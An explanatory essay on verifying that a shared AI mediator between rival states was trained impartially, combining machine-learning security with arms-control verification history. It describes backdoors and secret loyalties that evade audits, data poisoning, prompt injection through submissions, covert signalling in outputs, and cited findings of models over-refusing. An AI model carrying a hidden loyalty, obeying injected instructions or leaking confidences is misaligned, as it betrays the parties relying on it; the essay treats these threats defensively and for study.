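# How opposing parties can verify the training of a shared AI mediator

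## What a shared AI mediator is and how one side could bias it

A shared AI mediator is a system that two parties to a dispute use together to look for terms both can accept. It hears each party's account, asks questions, and proposes terms or helps the parties frame their own. It cannot impose a decision. Businesses, divorcing couples and states at odds over a border could all use one. In a serious dispute, neither party will rely on the mediator until satisfied that nobody trained it to favour the other, and each must be able to check this without taking the other's word. The methods for doing so come partly from machine learning and cryptography and partly from arms control, where rival states have had to trust the same measuring instrument.

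*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 21 professional mediators, gives the usual definition of a mediator as a neutral third party who has no authority to decide the dispute but helps both sides reach an agreement they can accept. Thirteen of the 21 described holding caucuses, private talks with each side, where people admit things they would never say in front of someone they distrust. One mediator retold the textbook story of two people fighting over an orange. One wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, so a mediator who asks each of them why they want the orange can give both everything they want. This questioning works best in private, so a good mediator learns what each side most wants to keep from the other.

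### Where the idea stands

The best-known early system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024), which drafted group statements from participants' written opinions and revised them after criticism. The research organisation Forethought judged in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs published in 2026, that participants got value from it. The participants were members of the public discussing policy and had little reason to tamper with the machine.

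The most similar service already in use is an AI arbitrator, which drafts a decision rather than a proposal. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses, and only where both sides opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the tool summarises the claims, both parties check the summary, and a human arbitrator then directs the tool to produce a legal analysis and a draft award. The human revises the award, issues it and takes responsibility for it. According to the association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, the platform takes only monetary claims and offers no binding arbitration in California, though parties can also choose a non-binding award or a simulated arbitration. In May 2026, Dechert expected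 the service to expand to other kinds of dispute later in the year. The association considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts.

A builder who opts in relies far more on the association's reputation and the human arbitrator's signature than on anything he could learn about the training. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. Such awards are generally confidential. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* adds that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the human arbitrator reviews the draft. Trust in the association may be enough for a modest claim with a $2,500 filing cost, but two hostile states have no institution that both trust in this way.

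In cryptography, a trusted third party is someone to whom both sides give their secrets and who returns only the answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable AI model could fill this role. Its simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, a limit on inputs (32-bit integers) and a limit on outputs ("first" or "second"), and the system around the model lets nothing else out. Cryptography already solves this problem efficiently, but it currently cannot handle loosely defined questions about long texts, and most disputes consist of such questions.

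Shumailov and colleagues require that the model keep nothing from one use to the next, that the routes by which information enters and leaves be fixed in advance and open to checking, and that the model be both capable and trustworthy. They consider these conditions only partly achievable so far, and add that no standard exists for who should run such a system. They largely assume trustworthiness, since in their threat model somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of backdoors. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. This assumes most of what two states would need to find out if they suspected each other of planting a backdoor.

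The security technologist Bruce Schneier commented in March 2025, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, that trusting a shared AI mediator could be reasonable, since each party could take the model into its own laboratory and test it "a gazillion times", then have it deleted when the work was done. He also called the idea "still mostly science fiction". Private testing is a safeguard against crude bias, but a weak one against a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger may never type it.

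Part of this hypothetical mediator has now been built. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first working version. It runs language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Their six requirements for the system include correctness, confidentiality and verifiability, but not impartiality, which they did not test.

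Forethought sketched a neutral AI mediator that talks privately with all parties and searches for deals each would think well of. It would run under a trusted third party or, where the stakes are higher, on transparent code with cryptographic security. Forethought says the security that high-stakes negotiation needs "isn't possible today". It also says full verifiable neutrality "isn't attainable today", though that remark was about AI adjudicators, which decide cases. The remark applies almost as strongly to a mediator, because a party that follows slanted proposals for weeks can lose as much as one that receives a slanted ruling.

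### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, States A and B have fought a war and reached a ceasefire. They dispute where the ceasefire line runs and how much water each may draw from a river that crosses it. Both see some use in an AI mediator, but neither would accept one that the other had built alone.

The two states settle on an open base model with 32 billion parameters. A base model is a general language model that can be trained further for a particular use, and "open" means that anyone may download its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights fill about 64 gigabytes. The states will turn the base model into a mediator by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised body of data, here 60,000 sample conversations in which a mediator handles a dispute well. The training program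 adjusts the weights after each batch of 8 conversations, so a single pass through the data takes 60,000 ÷ 8 = 7,500 steps. A's language is spoken on several continents, while B's has few speakers and little text online.

### Where an advantage can enter

Partiality means any systematic advantage that the mediator gives one party. Somebody may plant it, or the mediator may inherit it unintentionally from its data. Either kind could lead a state to lose ten kilometres of riverbank, but the people checking the model should distinguish between them because they differ in how easy they are to detect. A careful comparison of proposals will often reveal inherited partiality, since nobody has disguised it, whereas a saboteur designs planted partiality to go unnoticed in that comparison. *AI Integrity* (2026) credits nation states with very high technical skill and almost no budget limit, and lists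 network intrusion, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and social engineering as their ways of gaining access. Both customers in the example fit this description, so either could be the saboteur.

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This is likely to put B at a disadvantage, because the model will have been trained on far more text in A's language, including A's histories of the war and A's names for the villages along the line. It may write fluent, well-argued summaries of A's submissions and flat ones of B's, or miss a conditional concession that any native speaker of B's language would catch. A could also have poisoned the training data deliberately, for example by publishing thousands of web pages that treat its own map as settled fact. Poisoning public datasets takes so few resources that *AI Integrity*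 lists it as the route open even to terrorists with moderate skills and small budgets. Neither state can afford to repeat the pretraining, so the mediator will inherit any bias in the base model, whether accidental or planted.

Fine-tuning offers a more direct route. At step *t* the program updates the weights θ by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/8) · Σ ∇L(xᵢ, θₜ),

where the sum runs over the 8 conversations xᵢ in the batch. L measures how poorly the current weights predict the mediator's replies in a conversation, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. (Training programs in practice use refinements of this rule.) Every conversation therefore pulls the weights a little towards the behaviour it contains. Suppose that A's engineers doctor 600 of the 60,000, one in a hundred. In a random order, about 580 of the 7,500 steps would include at least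 one of them. Each doctored conversation could look entirely proper on its own: a mediator asks the downstream farmers to move first, for some sensible reason, and the farmers agree. The slant would lie in how often the side that resembles B is the one to move first, and a reader who goes through the conversations one by one is badly placed to notice.

A mediator can also inherit bias at this stage. Omer Er, a lawyer commenting on the AI Arbitrator in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), objected that a corpus of past awards carries human biases and may entrench them. A and B would face the same problem if they drew their 60,000 conversations from real settlements, in which the stronger side usually did better.

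After fine-tuning, developers often have people or another model score the system's answers, then train it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader paid by A can bias the mediator by adding half a point whenever an answer favors A's interests. Even with honest graders, the scoring rule can introduce bias. If proposals are scored by how likely both parties are to accept them, the mediator learns to give more to whichever party refuses more often, which gives both parties a reason to refuse. Choosing a rule also involves deciding whether the agent should put first the values of the parties, the host institution or the client who pays. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this the "prioritization challenge" and argue that any answer will leave the agent at odds with at least one of them.

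The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, is the next place where one side could introduce bias. Changing it requires no training and takes almost no effort. A single line telling the mediator to start from the map of a certain year could decide the dispute, because every later proposal would count as a departure from that map. A prompt is also short enough for both parties to read in full, so it is the easiest of these places to guard, as long as the prompt they read is the one in use.

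During deployment, whoever hosts the mediator could load different weights, edit the prompt after approval, read the private sessions, or let the mediator carry over what it learned from one party in an earlier session. A party could also try prompt injection, which Forethought mentions, by hiding instructions in a submission so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Some advantages are accidental. In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association listed as a known issue that one page of its platform may wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement. In a construction case, someone would file a support ticket, but between A and B, the party whose statement seemed to be missing would suspect the other.

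### Leaked confidences

A mediator can make even-handed proposals and still seriously harm one party by passing on what that party told it in private. Suppose A publicly demands 60 per cent of the river's flow but privately tells the mediator that it could live with 40. If B learns the figure, A will get 40. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act for one side, treats the disclosure itself as the harm, whatever the opponent then does with it, because nobody can undo it. A mediator that leaks in both directions is bad at its job, but one that leaks mostly to B is also partial. Each party to a mediation needs two assurances that arms-control inspectors distinguish. Authentication assures the inspecting side that equipment is genuine and reports correctly, while certification assures the host side that the equipment is safe to use and gives away no secrets.

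Even on sealed hardware, the model's own answers can reveal secrets. Duddu and He trained their models to resist attempts to extract marked passages word for word, then had a second model check every answer for paraphrased secrets and rewrite the ones it flagged. Longer answers also take longer to produce, so someone timing the replies might estimate how many items two secret lists have in common. To prevent this, their system generates every reply to the same length and removes the padding afterwards. They report negligible leakage, but the secrets in their experiments were names and similar details that software had picked out of public test datasets. A negotiating limit is harder to hide because the mediator has to use it. If the mediator proposes only terms that it expects both sides to accept, B can infer from an offer of 45 per cent for A that A's limit is probably no higher than 45.

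A mediator can also be too secretive. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 frontier models, each acting for one person among several, and found that some refused far too much. With a prompt written for the purpose, Claude Sonnet still had a harm rate of 19.4 per cent on the paper's measure. Prompting and retraining both moved models along a trade-off between leaking and refusing, but neither removed the trade-off. Unlike those agents, a mediator must keep the confidences of two opponents, and if it never acts on anything it hears in caucus, it will miss the bargain in which one state gives way on the line and the other on the water.

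Forethought points to impossibility theorems under which a party will sometimes gain by misstating its position, unless the mediator's designers give up many good deals. Neutral training cannot remove this incentive, but it can ensure that A gains no more from misstating its position than B does.

### Secret loyalty

The worst bias one side could plant is a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to advance one actor's interests without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls that actor the principal and argues that technical researchers have neglected the problem. Regulators, customers and the press can object to open favouritism, such as a published rule that a model must defer to its maker, but a secret loyalty is meant to escape their notice. The paper reports that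 researchers can already train small-scale secret loyalties into open-weight models that then pass black-box audits. It also mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how the paper sorts these loyalties along two scales. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has chosen to a continuous assessment of every situation. Action breadth runs from one act specified in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. Applied to a mediator that is secretly loyal to A, the extremes look like this:

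| | One act specified in advance | Acts the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | When a submission contains a certain odd phrase, the mediator proposes the line on A's map. | After the phrase, the mediator does whatever helps A in that session: it hints at B's limit, softens a clause or lets a deadline pass. |
| **Always active** | In every session about the river, the mediator rounds the water shares in A's favour. | In every session, the mediator weighs whether it can help A unnoticed, and how. |

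The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor. It might be triggered only once while the mediator is in use, and ten thousand practice sessions without the trigger phrase would not reveal it. In the bottom left, the bias is present in every session, so anyone who does the calculations can find it. The bottom right is harder to predict, since even the attacker doesn't know in advance what the model will do. It also requires a more capable model, which must judge both its opportunities and the risk of discovery.

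Kwon and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. A general-purpose model has many possible beneficiaries, but the obvious ones for a mediator are the two sides, followed perhaps by the base model's developer, the host, and any ally with a stake in the river. Investigators can ask the mediator questions about each of them.

### Fingerprints, commitments and levels of access

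Several of the attacks above depend on swapping one file for another, and hashing is a good defence against them. A hash function turns a file of any size, including the mediator's 64 gigabytes, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Duddu and He use for model weights, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Officials in the two capitals could therefore confirm that they hold the same model by comparing the 64 characters over the telephone.

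A published hash also works as a commitment, because it binds a party to a file before anyone else has seen it. A can publish the hash of its half of the training conversations on Monday and hand over the conversations on Friday, and B can then verify that A altered nothing in between. Short secrets need one precaution. If A commits in this way to a minimum water share, B can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. A therefore joins a long random string *r* to the message *m* and publishes

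c = H(m ‖ r).

B can make nothing of *c* until A reveals both parts, and A cannot later pretend that *m* was something else.

To show which model is running, the hardware can provide an attestation, a signed statement of the program and model it has loaded. Duddu and He's version has the form Sign(H(weights), nonce), where H(weights) is a hash of the model's weights. The signing key sits inside the chip, and the nonce is a fresh random number from the party requesting the attestation, which prevents the host from replaying an old answer. The party that checks the attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The check also shows only that the file is the agreed one, so a biased model would pass if it was the file the parties agreed on.

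Whether the agreed file deserves agreement depends on its content, and how thoroughly a party can check that content depends on its access. With black-box access, it can put questions to the mediator and read the answers. With white-box access, it can also examine the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs, which is the only way to look for a disposition that has not yet appeared in an answer. There are also two records of how the model was trained. The training specification is the agreed document that fixes the base model, data, code, objective, random seeds and stopping rule. The training transcript records the order of the data, the settings and the saved states of the weights during training. A party that has both can try to replay the training, rerunning some of the 7,500 steps to check whether they give the recorded result.

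Giving the parties more access to check the model also makes it easier for them to cheat. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an adversary with an open model can work out hostile inputs offline. If B has a private copy on which to run the very large number of tests Schneier describes, B can also use it to try thousands of versions of its submissions until it finds wording that moves the line in its favor.

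## How rival states came to trust shared measuring equipment

Arms inspectors have faced the same problem with much simpler machines. Suppose one state has promised to lock away the plutonium from its dismantled weapons, and another wants to check that a sealed canister holds plutonium. A radiation detector can confirm this, but the radiation also carries information about the weapon's design. The state that owns the canister, known as the host, wants a detector that reveals only the agreed answer, while the inspecting state wants one that the host cannot rig to pass a canister of lead.

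The host certifies that the detector won't leak secrets, and the inspecting side authenticates that its results are real. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) consider either check fairly straightforward on its own. But each side wants to be the last to handle the detector in private, because the other could tamper with it after an earlier check. The host could fit a circuit that fakes the result, and the inspecting side could fit a transmitter.

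In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Brotz applies the same standard to both sides' checks, which is that the equipment must do everything the sides agreed and nothing more. The host checks for extra functions that could leak information, while the inspecting side checks for ones that could falsify results. Buying a detector on the open market does not make it neutral, because Brotz counts whichever side last had sole control of it as its supplier.

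The arrangement appears to favor the host, which demands total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspecting side accepts "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues identify two factors that reduce this imbalance. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so the host on one visit will be the inspector on another and has a reason not to abuse its position. Either side can also veto the design, so equipment that satisfies only one of them will never be used.

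### Designing the equipment together

Traditionally, one side builds the equipment and the other examines it once it is finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, mostly designs its own equipment and then lets the host country certify it. For items that contain weapons secrets, the host has tended to build the equipment, and the inspecting side may be allowed to examine it only in a very limited way.

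MacArthur and colleagues recommend that the two sides design the equipment together, build and test it together as far as they can, and each take home an identical "gold copy". Neither copy may include a black box, meaning any part, program or procedure that one side does not fully understand. The two sides' requirements overlap a good deal. Of the fourteen design principles on the Los Alamos list, two matter only to the host and two only to the inspecting side.

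Many of the shared principles are ways of keeping the machine simple. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, recommend little or no operating system. They would sometimes choose an older processor over a more powerful one, since the inspecting side has to account for every feature on the chip, even those the measurement doesn't use. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, would disable any unused hardware. They expected each further gain in confidence to cost more than the last, and believed no amount of money would bring confidence to 100 per cent.

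Simplicity matters because testing cannot rule out deliberate sabotage. Kouzes and Fuller warn of a "hidden switch", a covert feature that someone can trigger at will. Tolk (2007) explains in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that equipment with such a switch performs correctly in every test but gives altered results in actual use. A backdoor in a model poses the same threat. Kouzes and Fuller therefore want inspectors to read all the source code, rebuild the program from it with the original compiler, and confirm that the result is identical to what the machine is running.

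Joint design has limits of its own. In *Joint Development*, MacArthur (2011) notes that it can show whether a system could work but not whether it is working, and that it can create a false sense of security. Two states can collaborate well on drawings and documents, but building together is hard, and usually one ends up watching the other build. Joint design is also slow. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) reviews a long US–Russian project whose experts met twice a year in its early stages and held monthly telephone conferences. Luke thought they should have talked more, and that staff turnover caused delays. He concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together if the problem is narrow enough and they put in a great deal of work. Even then, he assumed that the host would supply the equipment, because it has to meet the safety and security rules of the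 host's facilities.

### Random selection and seals

If the host supplies the equipment, the inspecting side can still protect itself by choosing which unit to use. In the Los Alamos procedure, the host certifies several identical units. The inspecting side picks one for the visit and one or more to take back to its own laboratory, and both sides seal the rest as spares. They then test the chosen unit together before using it. The inspecting side never has the chosen unit to itself, but the host could not have known which one it would choose. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool.

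A small calculation shows how much protection it gives. Suppose the host supplies ten units, of which it has rigged *k*. The inspecting side uses one and dismantles three. The fraud succeeds only if the unit in use is rigged and the three dismantled ones are sound, which has probability

P(k) = (k/10) · C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose 3 units from *n*. Rigging one unit gives the host a 10 per cent chance of success, rigging two gives 13.3 per cent, and rigging three gives 12.5 per cent. With more than three the chance keeps falling. The host's best choice is therefore two, and it then runs a 53 per cent risk that at least one of them will turn up on the inspecting side's workbench. For a state that cares about its reputation, this is a poor bet.

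The calculation assumes that dismantling a rigged unit always exposes the tampering. In a paper in the proceedings of a 2014 Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues describe malicious changes to a chip that the inspecting side would probably miss. A saboteur can alter how a factory treats the silicon of individual transistors without changing the visible wiring. Some changes take effect only as the chip ages or at a certain temperature, conditions that the inspecting side's laboratory may never reproduce. If the saboteur altered all ten units this way at the factory, it would not matter which of them the inspecting side chose.

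Tolk's remedy for supply-chain tampering is the blind buy, in which the buyer purchases parts anonymously so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. Preferably, the buyer gets enough parts from a single batch to last the whole inspection programme. Some of the parts go to a laboratory for tests that may destroy them.

Random selection also depends on custody. The host must guard the units from the day it certifies them, and the inspecting side must be sure that nobody swaps its chosen unit before the measurement. Both sides rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened a box. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues suggest combining a seal with a video camera, since an intruder would have to defeat both at the same time. After the equipment has measured a secret item, the host will generally not let anyone take the equipment away for inspection, because it may still hold secret data.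 Inspectors would then be unable to find a hidden switch that worked only during the measurement.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is the equipment and procedures that release an agreed result while withholding the underlying data. MacArthur and colleagues observe that a barrier that hides the host's secrets well is equally good at hiding the evidence the inspecting side needs. The usual compromise is to report attributes, which are yes-or-no answers about whether a measurement passes an agreed threshold. A Russian-built system called AVNG reported three: whether plutonium was present, whether there were more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. It showed each answer as a red or green light, so the lights had 2³ = 8 possible patterns and could release at most 3 bits about each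 canister.

A barrier can leak information that its lights don't show. Tolk gives the example of measurement time, since a short measurement suggests a strong source. The barrier therefore also has to control timing, radio emissions and sound, much as Duddu and He had to pad their model's replies to a uniform length.

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that the AVNG had two modes, which let the inspecting side see more without exposing anything secret. In secure mode it showed only the lights. In open mode, used for plutonium that was not secret, it also showed the full measurements behind them. Good results in open mode would mean little if the machine worked differently in secure mode, so the designers divided the work between two computers. Only the control computer had information about what kind of item was inside and which mode was allowed.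 The measuring computer could send data to the control computer but receive none from it, so it could not detect whether it was running a test or a real inspection.

Even permitted output can carry a hidden message. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons found this problem at Sandia in the late 1970s, while working on treaty verification. Under a nuclear test ban, one state might place seismometers on the other's territory. The host would want to read everything they transmitted, and the inspecting side would want proof that nobody had altered it. A digital signature can reveal alterations while leaving the data readable, but some signature schemes use a fresh random number for each message. Simmons realised that whoever designed the sensor could choose those numbers to encode a secret message. The signature would still verify, and the host would see nothing wrong.

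More recent designs divide the equipment between the two sides. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose identifying the modules that matter most to each side, then letting one side supply a module in a way the other can still trust. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, apply a similar division to the half of an information barrier that holds the secret data. The host supplies the hardware and the inspecting side supplies the firmware, the low-level program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit to receive the non-sensitive result. The host knows the wiring, and the inspecting side knows how the program calculates the answer. The hardware could still run the program wrongly, and the program could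 still hide a secret in the non-sensitive result, but neither side controls the whole path from detector to display.

### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Philippe and colleagues wanted to remove the need for the barrier by never recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, the host has two cups with the same number of marbles, X, and wants to prove that the numbers match without disclosing X. The host prepares two buckets with 100 − X marbles in each. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the host is honest, both buckets hold 100, whatever X is. If the cups differ, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that at least one bucket will not hold 100, however the host filled them.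 A host that cheats five times in a row has at most a 1 in 32 (1/2⁵) chance of escaping detection.

For warheads, the marbles become neutrons. The host loads an array of detectors in advance with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector chooses which of two loaded arrays goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under inspection. Neutrons then pass through each object and add their counts to the preload. If the items match, every detector ends at the same expected total, N, and the image is blank. Random noise could still give something away, so the preload is noisy too. At a point where the warhead lets through *m* neutrons on average,

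Poisson(N − m) + Poisson(m) = Poisson(N),

where Poisson(N) is the usual distribution of random counts with mean N. The spread of the total depends only on N, so it reveals nothing about *m*.

The detectors contain no electronics. One type is a gel full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Because a correct measurement leaves no secret in the gel, the inspector can examine the detectors afterwards, which an ordinary information barrier does not allow. In simulations with 367 detectors, a total of N = 1,000 was enough to reveal that someone had removed or replaced a large part of the object. However, if the host puts a detector in the wrong place, even by accident, the picture may show part of the design.

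A rival group at Sandia objected that the host has to control the template, the loading and the measurement, so the inspector has little reason to trust the result. Sandia Lab News' *Overcoming the trust barrier in NW verification measurements* describes the group's alternative, called CONFIDANTE. A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings, half of which is the inverse of the other half. Two identical objects on opposite sides cancel each other out, so the detector shows a steady rate as the cylinder turns. The inspector can run the measurement and watch the data in real time. In a first test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres cancelled out and two different objects did not. Slight misalignment could still reveal an object's outline.

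Both methods compare one object with another, so they prove only that the two match. Somebody first has to establish that the reference object is a real warhead. If the host slips a fake past the inspectors at that stage, every later fake that matches it will pass.

### What states built and what they used

The equipment used under treaties was simpler than any of this, and one side usually designed it. In the late 1980s, Sandia developed a neutron detector for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The detector helped inspectors tell banned missiles from permitted ones. Under the later START and New START treaties, inspectors used the same kind of measurement to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

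CargoScan, the X-ray machine that American inspectors used at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, came entirely from the United States, despite its reputation as a joint development. The Center for Humane Technology corrected a guest on its podcast who had described it that way, and a history of the INF inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website supports the correction. Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors use approved sensors and imaging devices at the plant, which made the permitted SS-25 missile, a weapon that looked similar to the banned SS-20. Soviet engineers constructed the buildings for the scanner, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures before anyone could switch it on.

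This approval nearly failed. In February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the car until 9 March, when plant officials took it away and two more missiles left without being X-rayed. Secretary of State James Baker then protested, in what was believed to be the highest-level complaint under the treaty until then (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Delegations from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the treaty. The scanner was running by the end of March. Certification covers questions like the Soviet ones about tapes and safety, but the two sides were still arguing about them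 after the scanner had arrived.

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, in force from 2002, many states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory and took part in certifying the aircraft and sensors beforehand. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The observed state could inspect the aircraft before a flight or insist on supplying its own. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

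The IAEA shares some instruments with two regional inspectorates: Euratom, which covers the European Union, and ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991 after decades of nuclear rivalry. The inspectorates can use the same camera or detector, but each must be able to reach its own conclusions. This precedent for sharing is useful but limited, because civil nuclear material seldom involves secrets as sensitive as a warhead's design.

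The most serious attempt to combine shared equipment with weapons secrets was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched in 1996. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the three parties concluded that every available measuring method could reveal weapons secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose to check only specific attributes, with an information barrier to hide the raw data. The host country would manufacture all the instruments used on its territory and certify that they could not be used for espionage. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, called authenticating the equipment under these conditions the agency's most challenging task.

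American experts built a prototype and showed it at Los Alamos in June 1999, according to the *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes another American demonstration the following year, where a Russian delegation chose which sample the operators should measure again and examined the equipment up close. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years. In 2002, the American and Russian governments declared the initiative a success and ended it, leaving the agreements for implementing it to be negotiated later. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report on a seminar in Vienna, says those negotiations never took place. Shea told the seminar that authentication had remained unresolved.

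The United States, Russia and the IAEA all took part in the initial design of the AVNG. The United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov, where it stayed (Smith and MacArthur, 2019, *AVNG*). In June 2009, VNIIEF demonstrated it to American observers over three days. The machine stood in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room elsewhere with a telephone line to the operators. Each afternoon the observers watched a video of the morning's measurements (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG System Demonstration*).

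The Americans could watch the AVNG only on video, so they checked that the footage was genuine. Every morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in that day's footage. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They chose which of four certified plutonium samples the operators would measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container, which correctly failed. The machine showed the correct lights for every sample, including an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It shut itself down when the operators opened a door or cut the power. These tests are good evidence that the machine in the video worked on those three days, but they would not have revealed a hidden switch that nobody activated. The AVNG was never used under a treaty.

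The United Kingdom and Norway went further in building equipment together. In 2007 they began jointly developing a simple information barrier with a pass-or-fail output, according to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation. The barrier uses gamma rays to look for plutonium-239 and check the isotopic ratio. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) were able to test its robustness in *Investigating the method of UK* because the two countries had published the algorithm. The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and British inspectors monitored the dismantling of a pretend weapon. They swapped roles in 2010, when the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to slides from the UK government (2012). However, Britain and Norway are allies, and no treaty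 has yet called for their barrier. Philippe and colleagues praised it but doubted that electronic equipment of this kind could convince "truly skeptical" parties.

The states that relied on shared equipment accepted machines that one side had built and the other had approved, to answer narrow questions such as how long a missile stage was or whether neutrons were present. Jointly designed systems that could examine weapons secrets have so far only been demonstrated. Benz and Tolk wrote in 2018 that satisfying both sides at once was still hard after 30 years of research, and that programmable devices made it harder.

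### From a detector to a mediator

Some of the difficulty disappears when the instrument is a file. No factory can make two identical detectors, but States A and B can copy the mediator's 64 gigabytes exactly and compare hashes. They then need not argue over who inspects the weights last, since each can study its own copy in private and neither can alter the agreed version unnoticed. Each can also retrain a copy or cut parts out of it and still have an intact one. A detector that has measured a warhead is usually off limits afterwards, but if the mediator's weights stay fixed during use, the states can erase the session records and keep studying the weights. This could matter a great deal if one state became suspicious after a proposal.

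Random selection is also useless for checking the weights, because copies of a model are identical. Dismantling three of ten detectors provides evidence about the other seven, which may differ, but ten copies of a model either all have the same backdoor or have none. Each state already has a copy to examine, but lacks a reliable way to recognise a backdoor in it.

Brotz's distinction between two kinds of comparison explains why this is so hard. In an exact comparison, inspectors match a product bit by bit against a copy they already trust. In a functional comparison, they have no such copy, so they must work out whether the product does what the previous stage of development specified and nothing else. They might check, for example, whether a compiled program is faithful to its source code. Exact comparisons leave very little doubt, but functional ones leave more, and the tools for many of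 them don't exist yet. An X-ray, for instance, can show how a chip is wired but not what a program on it will do.

Inspectors of ordinary software can read source code that people wrote, but an automatic process produced the mediator's 32 billion weights. The closest equivalent to source code is the training program and the data, and someone who had read all of both still could not say how the model would answer a particular submission. Matching hashes is an exact comparison, but judging whether the mediator is impartial requires a functional one. Brotz suggests measuring how well functional methods work by having one organisation plant changes and another look for them without being told where they are. The states could test their own methods on models with known backdoors before they argue about the mediator.

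The AVNG's other safeguards are also difficult to copy. Its measuring computer needed only the radiation, so its designers could withhold any sign of whether a measurement was a test. A mediator has to read the whole case, and an invented river or a badly imitated diplomat may reveal that the case is a test. Russian institutes could certify the mass and composition of a plutonium sample, and American experts could check the supporting data, but nobody can certify the fair settlement of a border dispute. The AVNG's lights could release 3 bits about each canister, whereas a 500-word proposal contains about 2,500 letters and, even at one bit per letter, roughly 2,500 bits, which is ample for the hidden messages that worried Simmons and for plain hints.

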